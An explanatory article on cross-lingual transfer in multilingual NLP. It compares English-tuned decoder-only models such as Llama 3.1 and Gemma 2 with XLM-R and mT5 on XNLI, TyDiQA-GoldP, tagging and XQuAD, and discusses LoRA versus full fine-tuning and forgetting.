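# Why open language models tuned on English can fail in Arabic, Bengali, Telugu and Korean

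## What is being tested when a model tuned on English is used in another language?

A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting pieces of it, usually the next piece. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, or single bytes if the tokeniser (the program that splits the text) has nothing larger for a script. To make the model do a particular job, such as answering questions about a passage, a developer trains it further on worked examples. Most such examples are in English, so developers often train on English and hope the skill carries over when the model is used in Arabic or Swahili. Some kinds of model keep most of the skill, but Llama, Gemma and other open models, whose weights anyone can download, sometimes lose almost all of it. The proposed explanations for this loss conflict.

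### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining uses a large amount of general text. Meta's Llama team trained Llama 3 to predict the next token on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language but does not reliably follow instructions. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on many kinds of requests paired with good responses. Meta combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and released the result as a separate "Instruct" version. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (8B stands for eight billion weights) are therefore different models, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. The developers of OLMo 2 7B released a checkpoint after every stage, so a researcher can look for the stage at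 which a change begins. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages as the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a last round of reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning on a single task is narrower: a developer takes a base or instruction-tuned model and trains it on, say, a few thousand English questions with their passages and answers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, is the cheaper alternative. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply whatever passes through a layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

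W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts out as all zeros, so W′ equals W at the first step and training begins exactly where pretraining left off. (In practice a constant, α/r, also multiplies BA.)

Borchert, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Language Fusion for Parameter-Efficient Cross-lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with r = 64 and α = 128. The model is 4,096 numbers wide (*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities*, 2025), and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. The LoRA matrices B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights, about 3 per cent of that.

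Subtracting LoRA's correction BA recovers the pretrained weights W. But while the correction is in place, the layer computes Wx + BAx for every input x, whatever the language of the text. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on English benchmarks, which doesn't show how either method affects a model's Telugu.

### Three kinds of model, and what each one produces

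A multilingual encoder processes a whole text in both directions at once and outputs a numerical representation of each token. Google's mBERT, a classic example, learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages by filling in masked words. XLM-R learned in much the same way from a much larger collection of web text in 100 languages. For question answering, a small extra layer on top of the encoder marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, so the model extracts the answer instead of generating text.

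Sequence-to-sequence models such as mT5, which was pretrained on web text in 101 languages, use an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output token by token. Decoder-only models (Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, BLOOM) have no separate encoder. In these models, the prompt and answer form one sequence, and each token depends only on the tokens before it.

Different models answer questions in different ways. A fine-tuned mBERT that gets a Telugu question wrong will still return a stretch of the Telugu passage. Llama can return anything, including the right answer in English, a paraphrase, the right name with the wrong case ending, or a chatty sentence that contains the answer. Comparing encoders with decoder-only models on such a task therefore mixes how well the skill transferred with how much room the model had to get the form of the answer wrong. mT5 is a useful control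 because it also writes its answers.

Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, and there are newer models of about its size, such as Qwen3.5-9B. But it is still used as a reference point. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multilingual model, includes it in its comparisons.

### Zero-shot transfer and the two ways of translating

The review *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) describes zero-shot cross-lingual transfer as fine-tuning a multilingual model on labelled data in one language, then applying it to another language with no further fine-tuning.

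"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in the same literature. In work on prompting, it means that the prompt contains no worked examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses this second sense when it reports a "0-shot" score of 68.9 for its 8B model on the multilingual maths test MGSM. That model had not been tuned on English maths alone and then tested in other languages. A model tuned on Telugu questions and prompted without examples is also zero-shot in the prompting sense but not in the transfer sense. From here on, "zero-shot transfer" always means the two-step procedure.

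*TyDi QA*, a question-answering dataset by Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), includes the Russian question "Как далеко Уран от Земли?" ("How far is Uranus from Earth?"). The accompanying passage gives the distance as "от 2,6 до 3,15 млрд км" (from 2.6 to 3.15 billion km).

In zero-shot transfer, a model is fine-tuned only on English questions, passages and answers. It is then given a question and passage in Russian and must answer with a Russian phrase.

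Translate-test means translating the test inputs into English and giving them to the model tuned on English. A translation system converts the question about Uranus and its passage from Russian, so the tuned model sees only English. The model also answers in English, so scoring requires an English reference answer. Borchert and colleagues obtained one by putting markers around the answer in the original passage before translating it, and they discarded any question whose markers were not preserved in the translation.

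Translate-train means translating the English training data into the target language and fine-tuning on the result. The question about Uranus stays in Russian, and the model has trained on Russian questions translated from English. Here too the answer has to remain findable in the translated passage. *A cost-benefit analysis of cross-lingual transfer methods* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2021) gives a Portuguese example in which a passage places the headquarters of the Congregation of Holy Cross in Rome. Markers around "Rome" in the English passage enclose "Roma" after translation. Translating the English training set took about 34 hours with an open-source system and 6 with a commercial one. This only has to be done once, whereas translate-test adds the translator's delay to every question.

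Papers use these labels for somewhat different experiments. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT directly on translated data for *XTREME*, a benchmark covering 40 languages, while Borchert and colleagues tuned on English first and then on the translations. For translate-test, the XTREME team used a different model, an English-only BERT. Gains from translation are therefore not necessarily comparable across papers.

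Nearly all of this work uses English as the source language because the labelled data is in English, but English is not obviously the best choice. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (Turc, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested other source languages with mBERT and mT5 on three tasks. In five of the six combinations of model and task, another language, often German or Russian, worked better than English. The exception was mT5 on question answering.

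### The test sets

TyDiQA-GoldP is the most important test for generated answers. It simplifies TyDi QA by giving the model only the passage that contains the answer and including only answerable questions. It covers English, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. People who did not know the answer wrote the questions in their own language, so the wording of question and passage often differs. Clark and colleagues counted the words each question shares with the text around its answer. For Arabic, the average was 0.26 in TyDiQA-GoldP and 1.29 in XQuAD, so matching words helps a model much less in TyDiQA-GoldP.

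XQuAD, described in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), is a similar but easier test. It consists of 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from the English dataset SQuAD, which professional translators put into Spanish, German, Greek, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Chinese and Hindi. XNLI requires a label instead of an answer in words. The model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Human translators produced its test sets in 14 languages besides English. Guessing among the three labels scores about 33 per cent.

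Belebele tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) prompts the model to give only the number of the right choice, so it cannot lose marks for answering in the wrong language. For XQuAD, the same paper prompts the model to answer in the exact words of the passage. MGSM is a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages, with numbers as answers.

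XQuAD and XNLI include Arabic but not Bengali, Telugu or Korean. TyDiQA-GoldP includes all four, but each language has its own questions, and Clark and colleagues state that scores are not comparable across languages. The translated sets, XQuAD and XNLI, avoid this problem. XNLI uses the same sentences in every language, though the text may still read like a translation from English.

### Exact match and F1

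The question-answering sets use two scores. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference for the Uranus question is "от 2,6 до 3,15 млрд км", six words, and a model answers "до 3,15 млрд км" ("up to 3.15 billion km"). All four words of the answer are in the reference, so P = 1. The answer contains four of the reference's six words, so R = 0.67. F1 is 0.8 and exact match is 0.

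If the model answers correctly but in English, "from 2.6 to 3.15 billion km", exact match is again 0. The standard SQuAD scoring script deletes punctuation, so "2,6" and "2.6" both become "26", and the two numbers in the answer match. None of the words match, because even "км" and "km" are different strings. F1 is 0.33, and for an answer without numerals, such as the name of a city, it would normally be 0. A near-zero score on these tests can therefore mean either that the model understood nothing or that it understood but answered in the wrong language or form.

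### Script, family, distance and amount of text

Transfer worked surprisingly well in the first models that researchers tried, though with real losses. Philippy and colleagues recount that mBERT and XLM-R both carried tasks over from English, although they were pretrained only on separate text in each language, without translated sentence pairs. In XTREME's tests on XNLI, mBERT scored on average 16.5 points lower in the other languages than in English, and XLM-R 10.2 points lower. On TyDiQA-GoldP, exact match fell by 22.2 and 13.3 points respectively. Some of the loss in such tests comes from differences between datasets rather than languages. When Clark and colleagues tuned mBERT on English SQuAD and tested it on TyDi QA, it reached an F1 of 60.3 on Arabic and 49.3 on Telugu, but only 73.4 on English, because TyDi QA's questions are unlike SQuAD's.

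It is hard to tell whether script explains the uneven losses, because four properties of a language tend to occur together: its script, its family, its distance from English in grammar and sound, and how much text exists in it. The eight TyDiQA-GoldP languages combine these properties in different ways. The article counts below come from XTREME and date from around December 2019.

| Language | Script | Family | Wikipedia articles (millions) |
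|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | Indo-European (Germanic) | 5.98 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | Indo-European (Slavic) | 1.58 |
| Arabic | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 1.02 |
| Indonesian | Latin | Austronesian | 0.51 |
| Finnish | Latin | Uralic | 0.47 |
| Korean | Hangul | Koreanic | 0.47 |
| Bengali | Bengali | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | 0.08 |
| Telugu | Telugu | Dravidian | 0.07 |
| Swahili | Latin | Niger-Congo | 0.05 |

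Script alone is a poor guide to how well a model will do in another language. Swahili shares its script with English but is a low-resource language, with little digital text or labelled data. Russian uses Cyrillic but has about thirty times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili. On XNLI, which tests both languages on the same sentences, mBERT scored 67.8 on Russian and 49.7 on Swahili. XLM-R narrowed the gap, scoring 79.1 on Russian and 71.2 on Swahili.

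The comparison between Russian and Swahili shows that a shared script is not enough. Russian has more text, but it is also distantly related to English and Swahili is not, so the comparison does not show that the amount of text is what counts. Finnish and Korean are a better test of script, because they had equally large Wikipedias and are both unrelated to English, but only Finnish uses the Latin alphabet. Bengali and Telugu are a better test of language family, because they have similarly little text and both use non-Latin scripts, but only Bengali belongs to the same family as English.

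A language related to English can differ from it more in word order than an unrelated one does. Bengali is related to English but puts its verbs last, while the unrelated Indonesian and Swahili share English's order of subject, verb and object. Philippy and colleagues concluded that word order was potentially the most important linguistic factor for encoders. They also noted that in earlier studies, language pairs with few words in common usually differed in word order too, so an effect of one could be mistaken for an effect of the other.

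The same caution applies to decoder-only models. When Borchert and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on English, exact match scores fell to a few per cent in all eight other TyDiQA-GoldP languages, including Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet.

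## How far do decoder-only models fall behind multilingual ones, and on which tasks?

The near-zero scores for Llama and Gemma come from a zero-shot transfer baseline that Borchert and colleagues ran while testing FLARE, a method that mixes English and target-language representations inside LoRA's small matrices. They ran this baseline on an encoder, a sequence-to-sequence model and two decoder-only models, so it also allows a fairly direct comparison of the three kinds.

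### Four models tuned on English

The models were XLM-R Large (550 million weights), mT5-XL (3.7 billion), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Borchert and colleagues tuned each one on English with LoRA, merged the correction into the weights, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so repeating the run with different seeds shows how much the score depends on chance.

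The team trained XLM-R and mT5 on ten passes through the English data, but Llama and Gemma on three. To save memory, it also stored each weight of Llama and Gemma in four bits, using a technique called QLoRA. It trained these two models to write their predictions as text.

For question answering, the English training data came from TyDi QA, so the mismatch between SQuAD and TyDi QA questions can't explain a collapse. For XNLI, the team used the crowd-sourced English sentence pairs that XNLI builds on. The third task, NusaX, tests sentiment classification of short texts in Indonesian and nine local languages of Indonesia. The team lists SmSA, an Indonesian sentiment dataset, as the source of the training data but does not explain how it became English training data, so the NusaX scores deserve less weight.

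Borchert and colleagues do not say whether they started from the base or instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. This omission matters because instruction tuning would already have shaped how the models phrase answers.

These are the average scores in the languages other than English:

| Model | XNLI (accuracy) | NusaX (macro-F1) | TyDiQA-GoldP (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 76.95 | 75.26 | 36.31 |
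| mT5-XL | 77.92 | 74.72 | 45.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.40 | 71.74 | 2.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.47 | 71.61 | 2.46 |

(Macro-F1 computes an F1 score for each label separately and averages them, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.)

Decoder-only models match or slightly beat the multilingual ones on XNLI and trail them by about three to four points on NusaX. On TyDiQA-GoldP they score close to zero. Random variation between seeds doesn't explain these low scores, since the standard deviation is 0.2 points for both Llama and Gemma.

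### No language escapes the collapse on TyDiQA-GoldP

An average can hide a mixture of good and terrible languages. This one can't hide much. Llama's average over eight languages is 2.36, so its eight scores add up to 8 × 2.36 ≈ 19. No single language can score above 19, and it could only reach 19 if the other seven scored zero. XLM-R's worst language, Arabic, scores 24. So even before looking at any individual language, it follows that Llama does worse in its best language than XLM-R does in its worst, whatever the script. The scores for each language are lower still than that bound:

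| Language | XLM-R Large | mT5-XL | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.05 | 55.23 | 55.61 | 60.08 |
| Arabic | 24.27 | 30.94 | 2.41 | 1.63 |
| Bengali | 32.78 | 43.89 | 0.00 | 2.46 |
| Finnish | 30.15 | 35.56 | 5.22 | 3.20 |
| Indonesian | 44.51 | 49.59 | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| Korean | 29.92 | 41.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 30.15 | 41.47 | 5.49 | 2.77 |
| Swahili | 40.27 | 50.63 | 2.52 | 1.87 |
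| Telugu | 58.42 | 73.54 | 1.06 | 6.61 |

Llama and Gemma learned the task in English, where they match or beat mT5 and score well above XLM-R. They show no ability to do it in other languages, at least as measured by exact match. Across five runs, Llama got no Bengali answers exactly right.

The models also do badly on Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili, which use Latin script, so non-Latin scripts don't explain the failures. Llama averages 3.1 on those three languages and 1.9 on the five that use other scripts. Gemma averages 2.0 on the Latin-script languages and 2.7 on the rest, mainly because of Telugu, its best language. Differences this small between scores near zero carry little information.

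XLM-R and mT5 both score higher in Telugu than in English. The Telugu questions are different from the English ones and may be easier, so it is fairer to compare Llama's Telugu score of 1.06 with mT5's 73.54 in Telugu than with Llama's own 55.61 in English.

The team reports only exact match for this task, so we can't tell how much of the collapse is a failure to understand and how much is a failure to answer in the expected form. The team also read 200 answers from Llama and Gemma by hand. Most of the errors were answers unrelated to the question, and a smaller number were correct answers that did not match the reference. But the team was checking whether bad translations were hurting FLARE, so we can learn little from this about the models trained only on English.

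The language of the input is unlikely to be the whole reason for Llama's collapse. Llama still scored only 2.5 when the team translated the test into English, although it scores 55.6 on TyDiQA-GoldP's own English questions. It reached 42.8 after further training on translated data. The way this experiment prompts, trims or scores the answers may be contributing to the low scores. The figure of 2.4 comes from one set-up and shouldn't be quoted as a general measure of Llama's ability.

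### Choosing a label

The same models that fail on Arabic questions do well on Arabic sentence pairs. On XNLI, the English-tuned Llama scores 79.6 in Arabic, ahead of mT5 (77.1) and XLM-R (76.7), and 81.7 in Russian. On TyDiQA-GoldP, it scores 2.4 in Arabic and 5.5 in Russian. Guessing would score about 33 on XNLI, so Llama still has a working grasp of Arabic after English tuning, but this grasp does not show up when it has to produce an answer.

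The averages make the decoder-only models look slightly better than they are. Llama scores higher than XLM-R in English (91.5 against 87.8) but averages about the same in the other languages, so it loses 14.1 points, against 10.9 for XLM-R. Most of Llama's loss comes from a few languages. In Swahili it scores 60.6, while XLM-R scores 65.5 and mT5 70.2. In Urdu the three scores are 62.6, 69.4 and 70.4. Gemma, however, scores 74.0 in Swahili and 71.3 in Urdu, better than either multilingual model.

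The results on NusaX are similar. All ten of its languages appear in Latin letters, and much of the decoder-only models' shortfall comes from Buginese, a language of Sulawesi. On Buginese, XLM-R scores 51.9, Llama 39.9 and Gemma 31.9. Without Buginese, Gemma's average is less than two points behind XLM-R's, and Llama's is two to three points behind.

### Tagging every word

Tagging falls between choosing one label and writing an answer. The model has to label each word separately, for instance as a noun or a verb, or as part of the name of a person or place. The labels are the same in every language, as on XNLI, but the model has to get the individual words right, as it does when it answers a question.

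Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) tuned XLM-R, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on English data for two tagging tasks and natural language inference (the task in XNLI), then tested them in other languages. This is a small experiment in the appendix of *Rethinking what Matters*, which is mainly about encoders. The languages are a harder set than those of Borchert and colleagues, because the tagging tests include African languages and the inference tests add Indonesian, Burmese and several African languages to XNLI.

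| Task | Tested on | XLM-R | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | English | 96.2 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| | other languages | 62.0 | 38.8 | 49.1 |
| Name tagging | English | 82.0 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
| | other languages | 49.1 | 31.6 | 35.9 |
| Inference | English | 83.5 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| | other languages | 54.6 | 56.5 | 55.0 |

On inference, the three models score within two points of one another outside English. Their ranking means little, because in the same paper's main experiments XLM-R scores 58.6 on inference after English tuning, which would put it first. On tagging, XLM-R is clearly ahead. It leads by about three to ten points in English, and in the other languages its lead over Llama grows to 23 points in part-of-speech tagging and 17 in name tagging.

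The need to write in another language doesn't fully explain the collapse on TyDiQA-GoldP. A model tuned only on English answers has never had to write one in Telugu, and may drift into English or something else. But Llama also loses more than half of its English score on tagging, where the tags are the same in every language and the model doesn't have to write any Telugu or Swahili.

One possible reason is that a decoder-only model has to tag a word without seeing what follows it, and what follows often determines whether the word is a noun or a verb. That would lower Llama's scores in English too, and may be why it trails there. The effect could be larger in other languages because developers commonly attach a word's tag to its first token. An English word is often a single token, so the model sees the whole word before tagging it. If the tokeniser cuts a word into five pieces, a left-to-right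 model has to predict the tag after seeing only the first, while an encoder sees all five. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how they attached the tags, so this is a guess about the mechanism, but it would be easy to test by tagging the last piece instead of the first.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried realignment, a method that helps encoders, on Llama. Before any tuning on the task, it trains the model to represent a sentence and its translation alike. Realignment raised XLM-R's scores, most of all in low-resource languages that the model had not seen in pretraining. With Llama the results were mixed. Part-of-speech tagging rose from 38.8 to 41.9 and inference from 56.5 to 57.8, but name tagging fell from 31.6 to 30.2. Nguyen and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They also worry that a model that generates text may become more likely to answer in the wrong language if it represents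 all languages alike.

### How much of the English skill survives

Raw scores on these tasks are hard to compare, because a model that guesses gets 33 on inference and close to nothing on question answering. A rough common measure is the share of a model's English score that survives in the other languages. For inference it makes sense to subtract the 33.3 points of guessing from both scores first. Llama's XNLI figures then give (77.4 − 33.3) / (91.5 − 33.3) = 0.76. The same calculation for the rest gives these percentages:

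| Task and team | What the model has to produce | XLM-R | mT5-XL | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (FLARE experiment) | one of three labels | 80 | 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Inference (realignment experiment) | one of three labels | 42 | – | 41 | 37 |
| Name tagging (realignment experiment) | a tag for each word | 60 | – | 44 | 49 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (realignment experiment) | a tag for each word | 64 | – | 43 | 53 |
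| TyDiQA-GoldP (FLARE experiment) | an answer of one or more words | 74 | 83 | 4 | 4 |

Figures can be compared only within a row, because the languages change from row to row. When the output is a single label, the decoder-only models keep about as much of their skill as the multilingual ones, trailing by five points at most. They keep noticeably less when tagging words, and almost nothing in question answering, where they must supply the answer itself. The gaps in tagging and question answering differ so much in size that they may well have different causes.

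### Prompted models and small tuned models

Several other studies compare decoder-only models with small multilingual ones, but most prompt the decoder-only model with a few examples instead of tuning it. Those that do are evidence of what such a model can do in other languages before it is tuned on English.

*Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU*, by Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen, used the same requests to a bank or a hotel, in English, Amharic, Marathi, Spanish and Turkish, for two tasks. The labelling task was to choose which of 62 intents a request expresses, such as a question about a savings account. The extraction task was to pull out the values in the request, such as an amount of money or a number of guests, and a value counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

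The prompted model GPT-3.5 came much closer to the tuned models on intents than on values. It trailed small models tuned on 100 examples in the same language by 3.2 F1 points in Marathi and 4.2 in Spanish on intents, and by 19.8 and 25.3 on values. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.0 on Marathi intents and 59.5 on Turkish ones, better than mT0-Base (a 580-million-weight, instruction-tuned relative of mT5) after tuning on 100 examples. It scored only 26.6 in Amharic. On values, its output mostly didn't follow the required format, and the team reports no scores.

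Razumovskaia and colleagues also ran real zero-shot transfer with the small models, from English to the other four languages. This helps with a question that the FLARE experiment leaves open, which is whether writing out the answer is a handicap even for a model with wide multilingual pretraining. After 1,000 English examples the scores were:

| Task | Model | Amharic | Marathi | Spanish | Turkish |
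|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | XLM-R Base (labels the sentence) | 32.1 | 47.8 | 71.1 | 59.5 |
| | mT0-Base (writes its answer) | 46.0 | 62.5 | 76.5 | 66.4 |
| Values | XLM-R Base (tags the words) | 35.7 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| | mT0-Base (writes its answer) | 20.5 | 23.3 | 55.9 | 33.9 |

mT0 transfers better on intents in every language and worse on values in every language, although in English it is slightly better than XLM-R on values too (81.9 against 78.0). In Spanish the difference is small, and in Marathi mT0 gets little more than half of XLM-R's score. So writing out words from another language does seem to cost a multilingual model something. It doesn't cost it everything, however. mT0 keeps over a quarter of its English score in Amharic and Marathi and two-thirds in Spanish, which is a long way from Llama's 4 per cent on TyDiQA-GoldP.

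The team acknowledges that the models have to differ from one method to the next, so a gap between a prompted GPT-3.5 and a tuned mT0 reflects both the method and the model. The same limit applies to Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Zero-Shot Multilingual Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*. They prompted nine models to find the words in a review that name what the customer is judging, such as the food or the service, and to say whether the judgement is good or bad. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.6 in English, 30.2 in Russian and 23.2 in French, and the prompted models generally fell short of mBERT and XLM-R tuned on the same kind of reviews. French is close to English and has plenty of text, so its low score suggests that picking out exact words is hard for a prompted Llama even in an easy language.

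Decoder-only models tended to do well on question answering in *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024), even without instruction tuning. The study compared prompted decoder-only models with tuned encoders on four tasks in eight Germanic languages, from English and German to Icelandic and Faroese. The decoder-only models tended to do poorly on name tagging and on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They saw two to four worked examples in the prompt, in the language of the test, while the encoders trained on about a thousand.

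Decoder-only models, then, have no general difficulty answering from a passage in another language. At least in Danish, Dutch and Icelandic, they do it rather well if the prompt shows what an answer looks like in that language. Nielsen and colleagues also found that asking for an answer of at most three words improved the scores drastically, because instruction-tuned models otherwise opened with phrases such as "The answer is". This makes it more plausible that the collapse on TyDiQA-GoldP has to do with the English tuning, or with how the English-tuned models phrase their answers. But Danish, Dutch and Icelandic all use Latin letters and belong to the same family as English, so one would expect the least trouble there.

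### The same training data for encoders and decoders

Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison on choice tasks in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*. They tuned encoders and decoder-only models on the same examples, drawn from nine tasks in 11 languages, then tested both on four tasks that neither had trained on.

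An encoder normally needs a new output layer for each task, so it can't handle an unfamiliar one. Statement-Tuning avoids this by turning every task into true-or-false questions. For example, to choose which of two sentences follows from a premise, it uses one statement for each candidate, claiming that the candidate is the one that follows. The encoder estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the candidate whose statement is more likely becomes the answer. The decoder-only models received the same data as ordinary instructions.

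| Model | Weights | XCOPA | XNLI | XStoryCloze | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (encoder) | 276 million | 65.5 | 47.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 560 million | 64.4 | 45.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 60.3 | 44.4 | 61.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 66.3 | 46.5 | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 62.2 | 41.7 | 68.3 | 82.7 |

XCOPA tests whether a model can pick which sentence follows, XStoryCloze whether it can pick the right ending to a short story, and XWinograd whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. Guessing scores about 50 on these three and 33 on XNLI.

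The encoders are competitive with the decoder-only models on XCOPA and XNLI and do better on XStoryCloze. On XWinograd they are barely better than guessing, while the decoder-only models score above 80. Elshabrawy and colleagues attribute this to the training mixture, which had little that resembled working out what a pronoun refers to. So neither kind of model consistently leads on multiple-choice tasks, which agrees with the XNLI results after English tuning.

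They also tuned mDeBERTa with task data in English only. On XCOPA, XNLI and XStoryCloze, it reached between 95 and 99 per cent of the scores it got after training in 25 languages. This was not purely zero-shot transfer, because the training mixture still contained translation examples, in which the model judged whether a sentence in another language was a correct translation. Without these examples, scores dropped on all the tasks. The method needs a finite list of candidate answers, so it cannot be used for questions that require a generated answer, where decoder-only models fail worst.

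### What these comparisons cannot separate

The comparison between mT5 and Llama should be the most informative one in the FLARE experiment. If both models generate their answers, the need to generate text can't explain why mT5 scored 45.9 and Llama 2.4. But Borchert and colleagues say that Llama and Gemma generate text, and are less explicit about mT5. A sequence-to-sequence model like mT5 can also be given an answer-marking layer like XLM-R's. If mT5 was, the comparison doesn't control for the form of the answer.

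Even if mT5 did write its answers, it would still differ from Llama because it has an encoder, it was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, and its pretraining text was spread much more evenly over languages. Any of these differences could produce the gap, and because the models differ in all three at once, their scores can't be used to tell which one does.

Size is the easiest explanation to set aside, because the models that collapse are the largest ones. Size doesn't help on choice tasks either. In the Statement-Tuning comparison, Llama 3.1 70B does worse than the 8B version on XNLI. The mix of training languages is harder to set aside. Both Statement-Tuning and the study of bank and hotel requests include an Aya model, from a family of decoder-only models that Cohere built to be multilingual. Aya 23 8B scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B on all four Statement-Tuning tests, and the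 newer Aya Expanse 8B scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B on intents in all five languages. A decoder-only model built to be multilingual is therefore not automatically better at these tasks. But these are choice tasks, on which Llama was not far behind the multilingual models. It would be more useful to tune Aya only on English and then test it on a task like TyDiQA-GoldP, which neither team did.

The tuning also differed. In the FLARE experiment, Llama and Gemma had four-bit weights and three passes over the data, while the other models had ten passes. Every question-answering example was limited to 512 tokens, which cover less of a passage in a language that the tokeniser splits into many small pieces. Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA for Llama but normally tune all the weights of their encoders. These differences don't look large enough to explain a drop from 46 to 2, especially in Indonesian,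 but nobody has checked.

The open decoder-only models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores can't be applied to Qwen3, Gemma 3 or later models without new tests.

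## Does fine-tuning on English erase the other languages?

Llama lost its skill on TyDiQA-GoldP after training on English questions, and the obvious possible cause is the training itself. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means they can lose earlier abilities when trained further on narrower data. If English tuning overwrites what a model learned about Arabic or Telugu in pretraining, that would be enough to explain the low scores. Checking this requires scores from before and after tuning. Snegha A, Sayambhu Sen and colleagues measured both for *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*.

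### Llama 3.1 before and after English SQuAD

The team trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the 87,600 English questions of SQuAD and tested it on XQuAD, which has the same questions in every language. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 4, and methods that leave the model's own weights frozen. The last column shows one of these frozen-weight methods, soft prompts. The scores are F1.

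| Language | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.3 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 54.5 |
| German | 68.5 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 42.2 |
| Spanish | 67.6 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| Romanian | 68.5 | 58.6 | 78.0 | 48.2 |
| Vietnamese | 71.2 | 43.5 | 75.3 | 45.5 |
| Turkish | 62.5 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 36.8 |
| Greek | 60.5 | 22.6 | 72.0 | 27.9 |
| Russian | 60.3 | 18.7 | 72.0 | 32.2 |
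| Thai | 63.2 | 16.1 | 75.8 | 11.2 |
| Hindi | 59.3 | 15.2 | 66.1 | 10.8 |
| Arabic | 59.4 | 14.4 | 68.9 | 25.8 |
| Chinese | 59.5 | 12.7 | 71.7 | 16.1 |
| *Average, five other Latin-script languages* | 67.7 | 53.7 | 75.4 | 44.9 |
| *Average, six non-Latin-script languages* | 60.4 | 16.6 | 71.1 | 20.7 |

Full fine-tuning raised the English score by five points and lowered the scores of the six languages in non-Latin scripts by 38 to 47 points each. German, Spanish and Romanian lost only 6 to 10 points, and Turkish and Vietnamese lost 20 and 28. Russian and Greek lost much more than Turkish, even though they are related to English and Turkish is not. So in this experiment the languages in non-Latin scripts lost the most, unlike on TyDiQA-GoldP, where Finnish and Indonesian fell as far as Arabic.

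With LoRA, every language improved instead, and the non-Latin group gained more (about 11 points) than the Latin group (about 8). Depending on the training method, the same model trained on the same English questions either lost most of its Arabic question-answering ability or improved it.

The full fine-tuning column comes from a single configuration, with a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of eight and two passes over the data. The team tried several settings for the other methods but lacked the computing power to do so for this one, and they say they aren't claiming that full fine-tuning is inherently weaker. The result shows that full fine-tuning on English can wreck the other languages, but not how often that happens when someone chooses the settings carefully.

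### How an English example changes an Arabic answer

Take a layer that turns its input x into Wx. In the simplest form of training, one step on an English example changes the matrix W by

ΔW = −η δxᵀ

where δ is the error signal coming back from the model's output, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Now feed an Arabic input x′ into the changed layer. Its output shifts by

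ΔW x′ = −η (x · x′) δ

The bracket is the dot product of the two inputs, which is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. So training on an English question affects an Arabic one to the extent that the model represents the two alike.

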